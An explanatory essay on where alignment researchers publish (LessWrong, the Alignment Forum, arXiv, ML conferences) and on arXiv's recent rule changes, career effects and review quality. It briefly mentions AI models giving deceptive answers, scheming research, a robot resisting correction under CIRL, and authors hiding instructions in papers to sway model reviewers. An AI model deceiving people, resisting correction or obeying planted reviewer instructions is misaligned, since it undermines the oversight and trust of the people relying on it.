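# Choosing between forum posts and arXiv papers for alignment research

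## The places to publish and how each one screens work

AI alignment researchers study how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, and how those systems might fail to. They first publish much of this work on LessWrong, a forum where anyone may comment, or on the Alignment Forum, a members-only site whose posts also appear on LessWrong. Other work goes to arXiv, a free online archive of research papers, or to the machine-learning (ML) conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which have the standing of top journals in other fields. Many projects go through several of these in turn.

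Suppose two researchers have tested whether a simple classifier can detect deceptive answers from a language model's internal activations, and have written up their results. They could publish the work as a forum post, with no formal review, or put it on arXiv as a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review (assessment by other researchers). They could also submit it to a workshop, a smaller meeting attached to a conference, or to the conference itself, which recruits peer reviewers and uses their assessments to decide whether to accept the paper.

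| | Who decides | Usual wait | Who can comment | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post | The author; a moderator if the author is new | Minutes, longer for newcomers | Any LessWrong user; only members on the Alignment Forum | A web address; scholarly search engines mostly miss it |
| arXiv preprint | Volunteer moderators | A few days, sometimes weeks | Nobody on the page itself | A permanent identifier, which search engines index |
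| Workshop paper | The workshop's organisers and reviewers | Roughly one to two months | Reviewers, and whoever comes to the poster | Usually a public page, outside the official proceedings |
| Conference paper | Reviewers and the senior researchers above them | About four months | Reviewers; at ICLR, the public as well | Published proceedings |

### The forums

Established LessWrong users can publish posts without prior review. Readers then vote each post up or down, with votes from high-karma users counting more, and the resulting karma score largely determines how long the post stays prominent on the front page. A post with a poor score remains online, but few people will see it. Moderators also choose which posts may appear on the front page.

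Moderators read a new user's first post before it goes live, and the site's onboarding text compares that post to a job application. Moderators also limit how often users can write if their contributions are poorly received.

LessWrong has a separate rule for text written by large language models (LLMs). The site's earlier *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong* let authors put such text in collapsible sections. The current rule, announced in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, puts it in a labelled box, the "LLM Content Block", with the model's name in the header. Light editing by a model needs no box, but the moderators expect one roughly when a model starts rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs. They look for unlabelled AI text by reading posts and using automated detection. They will probably reject a newcomer's first post if it was co-written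 with a model. The rule applies only to the text of a post, so the two researchers could have had a model write all their code and run their experiments.

The Alignment Forum screens people more than posts. The LessWrong team launched it in 2018 to succeed a smaller site run by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an alignment nonprofit. The team said then that two decades earlier it might have put the effort into a journal or conference, but that an online forum now promised faster and fuller peer review. Membership goes to people with a record of substantial alignment work. An outsider usually earns it by writing on LessWrong and having more than one post or comment promoted to the Alignment Forum by members or moderators. Until then, LessWrong readers can still read the outsider's posts, just as they can read a member's.

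### arXiv

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with doctorates or equivalent degrees in their subjects. They do not referee papers and they give authors no feedback. The standard in arXiv's *Submission Guidelines* is "topical and refereeable scientific contributions", which is to say work that a referee could assess, whether or not one ever does. Moderators can turn a paper down for lack of originality or significance, or for careless preparation, and they can move it to a different subject category from the one the author chose. The classifier study would most likely go under machine learning, one of the categories in the computer-science section. An author can appeal a refusal, though arXiv sometimes asks for acceptance at a conventional journal before it will consider the appeal.

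Some kinds of writing rarely get into arXiv, whatever their quality. *Policies for specific content types* lists several, including opinion pieces, very short work, course projects and proposals for future research. That excludes much of what alignment researchers post on the forums, where research agendas and brief notes on an idea are common.

According to *Availability of submissions*, a paper that nothing holds up appears on arXiv at 20:00 US Eastern time the same day if it arrives by 14:00 from Monday to Thursday, and on Sunday evening if it arrives on Friday morning. arXiv assigns the identifier only when the paper appears, so authors who want to cite the preprint in a forum post have to wait until then or add the link later. Readers cannot comment on the paper's page, but a critic can submit one formal "comments-on" paper about it, which goes through moderation like any other.

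Before moderation, a new submitter may need an endorsement, which is an established arXiv author's confirmation that the newcomer may submit in a subject area. The newcomer sends the endorser a six-character code, which the endorser enters on a form. Endorsers should know the person or look at the paper, and should refuse anyone unfamiliar with the basic facts of the field, but arXiv does not ask them to check that the work is correct. An endorser must have a certain number of papers in related categories, posted between three months and five years earlier. Each abstract page has a link showing which of the paper's authors can endorse, so a newcomer can look for endorsers through the papers they cite. An endorsed newcomer's paper must still pass moderation.

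### Workshops and conferences

At an ML conference, several reviewers read each submission and the authors reply to them. An area chair, a senior researcher responsible for a batch of papers, then weighs the reviews and replies. ICLR's reviewer guide says the aim is to determine whether a paper will "bring sufficient value to the community and contribute new knowledge". ICLR also requires authors to disclose any significant use of LLMs in developing or writing the paper. Review takes months, but the main ML conferences let authors post a preprint in the meantime.

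Workshops use a lighter version of the same process and have a lower bar for acceptance. Most don't include their papers in the official proceedings, so authors can submit a fuller version to a conference later.

Conferences have also begun to accept position papers, which argue for a view rather than report new results. ICML has a track for them, and NeurIPS opened one in 2025. NeurIPS (2025) reported nearly 700 submissions, of which 496 remained after withdrawals and early rejections. The organisers accepted 40 of those, or about 8%, which they acknowledged was a lower rate than in the conference's other tracks. Decisions also came too late for some authors to meet the deadlines for submitting elsewhere, and NeurIPS planned to keep the track's 2026 timetable close to that of the other tracks.

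### arXiv's new rules, October 2025 to October 2026

The position-paper tracks matter more now because of a change at arXiv. At the end of October 2025, its computer-science section began requiring review articles (surveys of existing work) and position papers to be "accepted at a journal or a conference and complete successful peer review" before it would consider them (*Attention Authors*, 2025). arXiv's staff said that LLMs had made such articles easy to churn out, and that most of the review articles they received were little more than annotated bibliographies.

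Acceptance at a workshop does not qualify either kind of article for arXiv, because workshop review "generally does not meet the same standard of rigor of traditional peer review." A commenter quoted this note from arXiv in the Hacker News thread that dw64 (2025) started about the change, but disagreed with it, arguing that specialists often review more carefully at a niche workshop than at a big conference.

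Suppose the same two researchers also write an essay, with no experiments, arguing that classifiers like theirs will stop working on more capable models. If a moderator classes it as a position paper, arXiv's computer-science section now won't accept it until a journal or conference does. Until then, they can publish it as a forum post or something similar. The classifier study can still go up on arXiv within days because it reports new results. 404 Media, a technology news site, at first gave the impression that arXiv had stopped taking any computer-science article still under peer review, and had to correct its story.

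In borderline cases, such as a conceptual essay with a small experiment or a short proof attached, the moderator's view of the paper matters more than the author's. Filing the essay under another subject won't reliably get around the rule, because moderators can reclassify it. Authors who mainly want something citable have other options. For example, the Stanford Digital Repository offers Stanford authors an immediate DOI, the standard permanent identifier for publications, for such papers.

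The rule may be poorly aimed. arXiv published no figures to support it, so *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Antoniak, 2026) applied two detection methods to recent papers. AI-generated text was more common among review papers, but there are so many more papers of other kinds that almost six times as many of them were estimated to be AI-generated. The rule also affects some categories more than others. Computers and Society, a natural category for work on AI governance, could lose half its papers.

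In January 2026 arXiv tightened endorsement. Until then, an academic email address alone qualified a new author, according to Gault (2026). First-time submitters now need an endorsement from an established author in their field, while people who have already posted in the same section do not. The mathematics section, where some of the more formal alignment work belongs, still endorses some authors automatically, but *Math Endorsement* requires both an institutional address and a claimed paper that a co-author submitted. Independent alignment researchers already needed an endorser, so the change made submission harder for newcomers at universities. A team with one established co-author can avoid the problem by having that person submit, but a friend who is not an author generally cannot submit for them.

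Since May 2026, authors who submit unchecked LLM output to arXiv have risked a year's suspension for a single offence. CERN Courier (2026) quotes arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, as setting the threshold at "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation". Citations to papers that do not exist would meet it, as would a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers. Research-integrity specialists in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of the idea but doubted that anyone could enforce it at arXiv's scale.

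arXiv allows authors to use a model to help write a paper, including whole paragraphs, if they report any significant use. Each author takes full responsibility for the contents, however the text was produced. Under LessWrong's rule, a paragraph that a model wrote belongs in a labelled block, even if the authors checked it carefully. Authors who plan to post the same write-up in both places should probably draft it to LessWrong's standard.

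Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has also limited each submitter to two new papers per calendar month, with no more than three active at a time. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), arXiv's announcement of the cap, calls it a stopgap while staff improve their moderation tools. arXiv had received 40,363 submissions in September, about twice as many as two years before. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its editorial advisory council, told reporters that a small group of authors was taking up so much of the moderators' time that good papers could wait "for days or weeks", as Gault reports. Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, the cap's first month, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026).

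Two papers a month is enough for most researchers, but the limit could constrain a mentor who submits for several junior teams, especially since rejected papers also count toward it, as Avasthi (2026) points out in a critique of the policy. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) notes that the cap applies only to the person submitting, not to every author, and expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns. Junior alignment teams may find that harder, because under the January rule the mentor is often the only one who can submit without first finding an endorser.

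## Who reads and trusts the work, and what it does for a career

Some people follow alignment research through the forums, some through academic publications, and many through both. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what neural networks compute by examining their internal workings. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's team in this field, recommends LessWrong and the Alignment Forum for keeping up with its "less academic half". A good post there can quickly reach people who already work on the problem. In 2023 forum users argued at length about whether such posts reach anyone else, and how much that matters.

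### Krueger, Byrnes and Manheim

David Krueger, an academic machine-learning researcher who works on AI safety, started the argument with a stylised account of conversations from the year before. He had been urging safety researchers outside universities and the big AI companies to write up their work properly and submit it to ML venues. They answered that this took a lot of effort and that everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

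Krueger replied that they were forgetting the people they didn't know. An ML researcher with the right expertise can't contribute to a problem they never come across, and more ML researchers were taking safety seriously as models improved. The others conceded the point but said they didn't know how to write ML papers. Krueger told them to learn or to hire someone, and they said nobody had the time or the motivation. Krueger concluded that the incentives were wrong, and that funders should make their money conditional on "legible outputs", which people outside the authors' circle can find, cite and assess.

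Krueger also suggested, in what he called a cynical thought, that staying unpublished shields researchers from competition. Anyone who wants to work on their area has to come and talk to them, and nobody more skilled turns up to criticise their work or make it obsolete. He said he wasn't accusing anyone of bad motives, and that not publishing has this effect whether or not people intend it.

The weakest part of his case is the claim that researchers use the forum to guard their territory. One commenter pointed out that anyone can follow a link to the Alignment Forum, while journals, with their paywalls and PDFs, are harder to access. Another thought forum authors risked losing credit, since academics give credit for papers and someone else could write up an idea that its author had only posted on LessWrong. The same commenter believed researchers who said academic formatting wasn't worth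 the time, and thought that if they were fooling themselves, they were more likely to be exaggerating how long a boring job takes than guarding their territory.

Some commenters described academic standards as hoops to jump through. Krueger agreed that this was partly true, but said it missed the value the standards have for academics, which he left for another time to explain. David Manheim, who writes for both the forums and peer-reviewed outlets, gave a partial explanation in the comments. He said that writing for reviewers makes him think more clearly and that the result gives outsiders something to build on.

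Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who draws heavily on neuroscience, made the fullest case against Krueger. He distinguished actual progress from signs of progress that others can easily recognize. Grants, jobs and status come from the recognizable signs, so he expected everyone, including academics, to neglect actual progress. On that view, a funder who pays only for easily recognized output strengthens an incentive that is already too strong.

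To clarify what the others wanted, Byrnes then added three more categories: (C) figuring things out, (D) communicating them to people who worry about existential risk from AI, and (E) communicating them to the ML community. A researcher who gets all their money and reputation from the existential-risk community has little reason to do E. Byrnes agreed that somebody should do it, but he leaned towards thinking the field already did too much of it at the margin. Safety researchers in computer-science departments do E constantly, and good ideas reach ML through them. For some people and projects, he thought, getting results into an ML conference would cut the amount of C and D they did by half or more, and by much more if it changed what they chose to work on.

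He also doubted that conferences were a good way to do E, because few ML researchers read any given conference paper and a blog post without forum jargon might reach as many of them for far less work. His experience was with neuroscientists. He writes posts with them in mind and emails the ones whose work he discusses. He was fairly confident that many more of them knew his ideas than would have if he had spent the same time on journal papers. Neuroscientists sometimes told him that he might be the first person outside their collaborators and referees to read their paper closely.

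Manheim thought Byrnes was doing the wrong calculation. Publication is a public good because the author does the work and other people get most of the benefit. Authors who ask only whether a paper is worth their own time will therefore publish too little, even if they answer correctly. Manheim also thought that forum authors did D badly, and that E would take little extra work if they wrote clearer posts. As for the neuroscientists, Byrnes was unusually proactive and had a PhD. Early-career researchers without one struggle to be taken seriously unless they have a record that is easier to assess.

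Both men liked arXiv as a compromise, since a preprint is citable and takes much less time than peer review. But arXiv's October 2025 rule on position papers has largely closed that option for conceptual essays, so people who write them must again choose between a forum post and full peer review.

Another commenter objected to Krueger's remedy itself, asking what a dozen more academics would add when thousands already depend on legible output for their funding. Someone replied that nobody was paying those academics to produce the right kind of output.

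Much of this could be tested. To find out whether preprints would reach experts unknown to the forums, someone could take a batch of suitable forum posts, turn a random half into preprints, and count the citations and follow-up projects from people with no connection to the forums. The same experiment would show how much of the benefit goes to people other than the author, which Manheim's argument depends on. Byrnes's estimate that conference papers can halve a researcher's real work is harder to test. Time logs would capture the hours spent on formatting and replying to reviewers, but not the projects that a researcher never started because they wouldn't suit a conference. Nobody seems to have tried any of this, and single cases prove little. For example, simulator theory, which treats a language model as a system that simulates characters, first appeared on LessWrong and later reached *Nature*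 through a joint publication. Byrnes could cite it as an idea that began to spread without a paper, though Krueger could reply that it eventually needed one.

### Finding, citing and trusting the work

Many outside readers look for research on Google Scholar, which mostly misses forum posts. A former research consultant wrote in a 2022 forum comment that preparing evidence summaries for decision makers in industry and government usually meant searching for published work. The consultant almost always excluded anything that Google Scholar and the publication repositories did not index.

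That is one person's recollection, but academics select papers in similar ways. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a study of the philosophical positions in 94 influential alignment papers, started from four "seed papers", which the researchers chose by their own judgment and by citation counts above 1,000 on Google Scholar. Two of the four, both from the AI company Anthropic, appeared only on arXiv, but a forum post would have had almost no chance of selection, however many people it had influenced.

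Part of the problem looks easy to fix. In the comments on *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, a January 2023 post, the writer Gwern Branwen explained that he got his website into Google Scholar by adding a few lines of code to each page that give its title, author and date. LessWrong still had no citation tool when Yalvacer suggested, in *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform*, that this was one reason policy reports neglect forum research. Someone offered in reply to review and accept the code if a volunteer wrote it. Forum authors can already make themselves easier to cite by posting under their real names.

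Google Scholar lists some posts from the Effective Altruism Forum, a related site. A commenter on *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* said this was because academics, including the commenter, had cited those posts in their articles. Bloggers can also use Rogue Scholar (2025), an archive of science blogs that gives each post a DOI and now tracks citations to it in the scholarly literature.

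AI search tools could make Google Scholar less important, depending on what their developers include. Ai2's research assistant Asta draws on scientific papers, and Ai2 has begun to publish data on which ones it relies on most, in *Making AI citations count with Asta*. Forum authors will presumably get little credit there. *Announcing Scry* describes a tool that searches arXiv and forum posts together. A researcher using Scry would find a post as easily as a preprint. By September 2026, its index held 500 terabytes of material from across the internet, according to *Show EA programmatic internet research* (2026). Consultants who follow a fixed search procedure will probably take longer to adopt these tools.

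There seems to be no published comparison of how often academics cite forum posts and comparable preprints. An answer in *Is there a place to find the most cited LW articles* recommends a one-time analysis of LessWrong from late 2023, but that analysis counts links between the site's own posts. The London School of Economics has come closer with a study of its own blogs. *How do LSE blogs impact the academic sphere?* (Arrebola, 2017) reported that scholars were citing them increasingly often, most of all the blog about research impact. Someone could do a similar study of the Alignment Forum.

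Papers that began as posts would probably have attracted more attention than ordinary posts even without arXiv, because authors convert the posts they think will interest academics and then put more work into them. Comparing the two groups would therefore be misleading. Results vary widely even among the converted posts. In 2022 Manheim gave citation figures for three papers he had helped move from the forums to arXiv. One, about the ways a measure stops working once people optimise for it, had 57 citations. The other two had gone up the year before, and Google showed no citations to them yet.

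Readers who find a forum post may not know how far to trust it. In *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source*, a student asks for help justifying LessWrong citations in a dissertation. One commenter recommends judging each post individually, since some resemble unreviewed academic papers and others are closer to news reports or textbook chapters.

Papers may deserve less automatic trust than they get. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) includes a pilot study that scored ten alignment papers on their research practices. None had independent verification. The result is rough because the sample was small and had a single coder, but even the upper end of the confidence interval for the share of papers with independent verification is about 28%. The papers scored highest on stating their limitations openly. An academic who trusts a preprint more than a post is therefore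 mostly relying on the authors' reputation and on the extra care people tend to take over a paper.

### What counts for jobs, study places and visas

For someone starting out, the most useful reader may be a future employer or supervisor. In September 2025 Nanda advised newcomers to mechanistic interpretability to publish their work, because public research is "your best credential". He thinks that if the research is good enough, it does not matter whether the author was in a prestigious PhD programme or working alone.

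Nanda listed the options from least to most formal. A blog post, on LessWrong or a personal site, is the simplest and a fine place to start. An arXiv paper is "much more legible than a blog post" and takes little extra effort if the post was already good, though others report many more hours. Workshop papers are next, followed by conference papers, which have to meet a fairly high quality bar, though acceptance also involves a lot of luck. He thinks people generally overestimate how good a paper has to be for arXiv or a workshop.

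A conference paper takes a fair bit more work, and he recommends having a co-author who knows the academic conventions. He thinks it is a nice thing to aim for, especially for people who need credentials, but notes that mechanistic interpretability "cares less about peer review than most academic subfields". His advice therefore applies a little less to researchers in more traditional parts of ML.

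Nanda had made an exception for beginners a few months earlier, in *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*. He wrote that in safety, doing work that people respect matters more than getting into conferences. But he granted that many of his readers were in a less fortunate position than he was, and that first-author papers at top conferences could give them a meaningful boost, especially the first one or two. He tells the people he mentors to do the best science they can for most of the project and package it for a conference only at the end. If the packaging makes the paper worse, they can undo it in the arXiv version.

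These views carry weight because Nanda hires researchers. He describes a hiring manager as someone making a bet on little information, while every applicant tries to look like the perfect fit. Managers therefore want evidence that is hard to fake. The best is a record of taking research projects from start to finish, which papers show well. If that record is strong enough, the interviews may do little more than confirm that the applicant can code and run experiments. But publications don't always make up for weak engineering, which is one of the most common reasons his team turns down promising researchers.

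Personal recommendations matter too, but Nanda says that standard references, particularly American ones, are so inflated that managers can use them only when they know the referee. This is part of why he values MATS, where mentors often know the people who are hiring. Participants in the programme spend several months writing a paper with weekly guidance from an experienced researcher. Some of his own participants, including people completely new to interpretability, have published at a top conference within months. They had good mentoring and had passed a tough selection process, so their results are weak evidence of what a newcomer can manage alone.

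Nanda has only an undergraduate degree. In a September 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he was often more impressed by an email about something interesting the sender had done, such as contributing to useful open-source software, than by membership of a well-known lab. By then he had mentored about 50 people, seven of whom were working at frontier AI companies. But he attributed his own rise mostly to luck, because he had joined a tiny field just before it grew. Someone starting now competes with many more people who have papers.

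Universities care more about formal publications than forum posts. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* calls formal publications the most relevant resource for an academic's career and the most obvious way for a newcomer to get an organisation's attention. In a 2018 interview (*Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*), Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, advised future alignment researchers to publish at least one paper before applying for a PhD. There are no good recent figures on how admissions committees weigh a forum post against a preprint. A supervisor who works on alignment may well have read the post, but other members of the committee probably won't know the forum.

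Published papers can also help with a visa application. The United States offers the O-1A visa to people with "extraordinary ability" in science and some other fields. Applicants without a major international award have long had to meet at least three of eight criteria, one of which is authorship of scholarly articles in professional journals or other major media. Peer-reviewed articles and published conference papers fit that criterion well. A LessWrong post is harder to fit under it, but could support a claim to have made an important original contribution, which is a separate criterion. Publishing at ML conferences may also help applicants meet the criterion of judging other people's work, because these conferences often recruit reviewers from among their authors.

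### A newcomer and an established researcher

Suppose the classifier study from earlier had a single author, a chemist by training who has no ML publications and knows nobody in the field. She should probably start with a forum post. It takes little work beyond the write-up, and she can publish it without an endorser if the LessWrong moderators approve it. A well-analysed negative result would be enough, because Nanda thinks well of people who release those and poorly of people who oversell.

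She can then send the post to the first author of the paper whose method she used. Nanda recommends contacting first authors rather than the famous names listed last, because first authors have more time. He also suggests asking for a short conversation about the work rather than for mentorship. If the conversation goes well, she may find a co-author or an arXiv endorser, and she will have something to show when she applies to MATS.

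After that she should publish in more formal venues than the forum. Manheim's point about legible records applies fully to her, since she has no degree or job in the field. An arXiv preprint and a workshop paper are realistic next steps. If she has a collaborator who knows the conventions, a conference paper is worth the extra months. It will help her more now than it would later, and even more if she wants a PhD place or a visa. If she is still finding out whether she likes research, she can put all this off. Nanda has beginners start with projects of one to five days, which they needn't publish.

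Now suppose the author has written on the forums for years, lives on a grant, and knows that researchers at the main AI companies read her posts. Byrnes was in roughly this position in 2023. He had published no peer-reviewed papers on alignment in two years of full-time work, had no immediate plans to, and said the decision wasn't even close. Another conference paper would add little to this author's reputation with her funders and could take months away from her research.

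Manheim's argument is strongest here, because she may have a lot that outsiders could use and little to gain personally from sharing it. The classifier study is worth putting on arXiv, since ML researchers who have never heard of her could build on it, but a note that continues a debate among forum regulars can stay on the forum. If arXiv turns something down, she can use another repository, as Byrnes did when it rejected a PDF of his introductory series on brain-like AI. A funder who wants more of her work in the literature could pay an editor to convert it, which would address much of Krueger's concern without making her grant depend on papers. One commenter on Krueger's post suggested making this somebody's job, because a specialist would do it more efficiently than researchers who each had to learn how.

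A researcher should be more careful about relying on forum posts if her circumstances might change. Her reputation is with a few hundred people who read the same site, and it won't count for much if she loses her grant and applies to a university, or needs a visa to take a job abroad. Peer review takes months, so she would need to have submitted a paper well before then.

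## Which format brings better criticism

Researchers also publish to learn what is wrong with their work, and a forum is the quickest place to do that. If the two researchers post their classifier study in the morning, a reader may have found a flaw in the test data by the evening. Even the fastest conferences take about three months, according to Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. He says in Transformer's article *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. In those three months, AI companies may have replaced the models in the study.

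Reactions to a preprint can be just as fast. Adam Gleave, the founder of the safety research organisation FAR.AI, told Transformer that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it takes place. But the reactions are scattered across social media, emails and other people's later papers, and a preprint by unknown authors may get none.

Conferences have the best coverage because they assign several reviewers to every paper that passes the initial checks, whereas forum users comment on what interests them. The founders of the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed venue that opened in October 2026, say that informally published work often gets no deep expert review unless it is very popular. LessWrong has tried to make up for this with retrospective reviews, in which users reassess old posts. Even some of the site's most admired posts still needed careful checking long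 after they appeared. In one round of these reviews, users nominated 88 alignment posts, and *Review AI Alignment posts* asked for in-depth reviews of the ten that voters had ranked highest, because people might be basing new research on them.

Forum posts can get more expert criticism than conference papers. A commenter who has chosen to read a post often knows the problem well, while a conference has to assign thousands of papers at once to whoever is free. The editors of the Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) dropped their single yearly deadline partly because assignments had depended on reviewers' availability and "not necessarily expertise". But forum commenters may also share assumptions, and an outsider who doesn't share them can find the forum unwelcoming.

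### The dispute over cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) is a mathematical model in which a human and a robot both pursue what the human wants. Only the human knows what that is, so the robot has to learn it from the human's behaviour. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, now a professor at MIT, developed CIRL with the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. Years later he argued on Twitter with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, about how the forum had treated CIRL.

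Hadfield-Menell began with a story about an economist who, in the field's early days, wrote a theoretical paper on alignment and posted about it on LessWrong. The theory was that alignment would have a certain property if certain assumptions held. He said commenters kept attacking the assumptions and nobody engaged with the theory. The economist asked him what the point of taking part was and, as far as Hadfield-Menell knows, never worked on alignment again. Hadfield-Menell wouldn't identify the economist. Habryka guessed that the story was misleading because, in his view, LessWrong users are unusually good at telling "if X, then Y" from a claim that X is true.

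Hadfield-Menell said he had meant CIRL as a language for stating a class of alignment problems precisely and comparing ideas about them, but forum readers took it for a proposed solution and rejected it as one. He had explained the difference to many of them in person, with little success. He expected at least four in five professionally trained researchers who tried to engage with LessWrong to have a similar experience.

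Habryka replied that the site had over 100 posts and at least 500 comments on CIRL. He had spent more than 50 hours on it himself, including time on the proofs, and thought it had received too much attention, if anything. He also said the critics were answering claims Russell had made, since Russell had publicly promoted CIRL as a new framework for building AI. One of their objections was that a robot that has already learned all it can about the human's wishes has no further reason to accept correction. Hadfield-Menell had never explained his position on LessWrong, where Habryka thought people would have quickly taken it into account.

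Hadfield-Menell asked why he would have posted there after seeing how exhausting it was for people who didn't share the community's beliefs. He also thought his critics should have relied on the paper itself. In most academic fields, a co-author's later speeches don't change what a paper claims. Habryka agreed that the paper was measured, but found it frustratingly academic, with no warnings against likely misunderstandings.

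Lawrence Chan, a former student at Russell's research centre, agreed with part of each side's argument. Hadfield-Menell had explained the intended reading to him several times, starting in about 2017, and Chan regretted never writing it up. He knew of little discussion of the point on LessWrong. Rohin Shah, another researcher from the centre, had stated there that CIRL was not a blueprint for an aligned system, and Chan took Shah's need to say so as a sign that the misreading was common. He partly blamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for handling the work uncharitably, and his own centre for not trying very hard to communicate. He also said Russell's public statements about CIRL had been somewhat unusual even within the centre, which fits Habryka's point that the critics were answering Russell.

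Habryka's figures show that the forum didn't ignore CIRL, but they don't show whether it understood CIRL correctly. Counting how many of the 500 comments treat CIRL as a proposed solution would settle much of the argument. Chan's account already makes it likely that a misreading lasted for years while the people who could have corrected it did so mostly in private. An academic in that position should probably post one clear correction and link to it from then on, even if the comments are unpleasant.

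The episode is a poor guide to what happens to an ordinary forum post, because CIRL was already a published paper with a famous co-author and attracted far more comment than most work. The episode also doesn't show that conference reviewers give better feedback, since the paper had been through peer review and people still disagreed about its purpose. The evidence that the forum drives academics away is even weaker. It comes from one anonymous economist, Hadfield-Menell's own experience and his estimate for everyone else. A survey of academics who posted once or twice and then stopped would be more useful.

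### Closed communities and reinvented methods

Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes a similar divide in interpretability. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language, were studying the insides of language models before "mechanistic interpretability" became popular, and a separate community then grew up around that name. Transformer reports that NLP researchers complain the newcomers "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream academic venues and so tend to rediscover existing methods.

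Part of this complaint is about publication. A newcomer who submits to an NLP conference has a fair chance of getting a reviewer who knows the older method and asks for a comparison. On the Alignment Forum, the people who know that method may never see the post. An arXiv preprint is easier for them to find, but nobody has to read it, so the complaint is mainly an argument for peer review. Saphra and Wiegreffe's explanation, though, is more about the communities than the format. They also say that established NLP academics have taken up the new label partly because students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

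Christopher Summerfield and colleagues put even less weight on format in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compare research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers relied too much on anecdotes, attributed human traits to the animals too readily and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming risks the same mistakes. They note that most papers claiming to find scheming come from a small, overlapping group of authors in a close community that expects very powerful AI soon. People sincerely worried about rogue AI may read too much into ambiguous results.

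Much of the work they criticise was already on arXiv as ordinary papers with methods sections. Reformatting a forum post as a paper would not have removed any of the faults they list. Outside reviewers might have removed some by asking for a control condition or a more mundane explanation of the model's behaviour. But a specialist workshop could reproduce the problem if it recruits its reviewers from the same group of authors.

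### How reliable is conference review?

In 2021, NeurIPS tested its reviewing by sending 882 submissions to two independent committees. Alina Beygelzimer and colleagues, who ran the experiment, found that the committees made different accept-or-reject decisions on 23% of the papers. The committees would have disagreed on about 35% if both had accepted papers at random at the same overall rate.

Most of the agreement between the two committees was over papers to reject. Out of every 100 submissions, each committee accepted about 23, but only 11 or 12 of those were the same papers, so each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. Chance alone would have produced about five papers in common, so the reviewers were responding to real differences between the papers.

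Nanda cites the experiment to show authors how noisy acceptance is. On these figures, one rejection is weak evidence that a paper is bad, and an author who has time to wait should usually resubmit. The organisers' analysis also suggested that a more selective conference would be even more arbitrary. That is a bad sign for position papers, since the NeurIPS track for them accepted only about 8% of submissions.

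However, the experiment measured accept-or-reject decisions, and comments matter more to someone who mainly wants criticism. A rejected author may still get a review that finds a mistake in a proof. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on a forum, where a post's reception may depend on who happens to read it in the first few hours.

Overworked academics increasingly leave their reviews to ChatGPT, according to Transformer. ICML has condemned this on its ethics page and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a model. For 2026, it let reviewers and authors choose between two policies, as the Alignment Journal founders explain in a survey of such schemes. One policy forbids LLMs, while the other lets reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their writing, but not to judge the work. About 40% of reviewers strongly preferred the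 ban, and about 30% strongly preferred the looser policy.

Some conferences have openly tried using AI to review papers. AAAI, a large general AI conference, gave each of the 22,977 papers under full review for its 2026 meeting one labelled AI review, with no score or recommendation. The reviews cost less than a dollar each, and producing all of them took under 24 hours. In 5,834 survey responses, participants rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, most strongly on spotting technical errors. Participants also found the AI reviews wordy, fussy about minor points and weak at judging novelty and importance. Only 13.8% of reviewers said the AI review had changed their evaluation. People chose whether to answer the survey, and authors liked the AI reviews more than the human reviewers did, so the ratings may overstate how good the AI reviews were.

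ICLR's 2025 experiment is better evidence because it used random selection. A model read more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews and privately suggested improvements, for example where a comment was vague or raised a point already covered in the paper. Of the reviewers who received suggestions, 27% revised their reviews. In blind comparisons, people preferred the revised version 89% of the time.

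These results weaken one of the arguments for conference review. For about a dollar, a forum author can now have a model check a draft for technical errors before posting it, and probably should. Specialised services charge about $30 to $50. Models are much less helpful for judging whether a result is new or important, which is where critics of mechanistic interpretability say newcomers go wrong. For that, an author still needs a knowledgeable person with time to read the paper, and such people are becoming more selective about what they review. The signatories of *Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability*, for instance, refuse to review papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated.

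### The Alignment Journal

In March 2026 Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced a journal intended to be nearly as fast as a forum and as thorough as a good traditional journal. In the Alignment Journal plans, they argue that ML conference reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated, come from too narrow a pool, and favour short-term gains in AI capabilities over understanding. They find forums fast but uneven, and note that universities give researchers little credit for expert comments there.

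Their main remedy is to pay reviewers, probably $500 to $2,000 per review. One possible scale starts at $100 plus $20 a page, doubles for an excellent review and adds $100 for each week the reviewer beats a four-week deadline. An ordinary review of a 20-page paper, delivered a week early, would earn $600. Some reviewers, including most government researchers and foreign students on certain visas, couldn't take the money, so the journal would offer to donate it to a charity of their choice.

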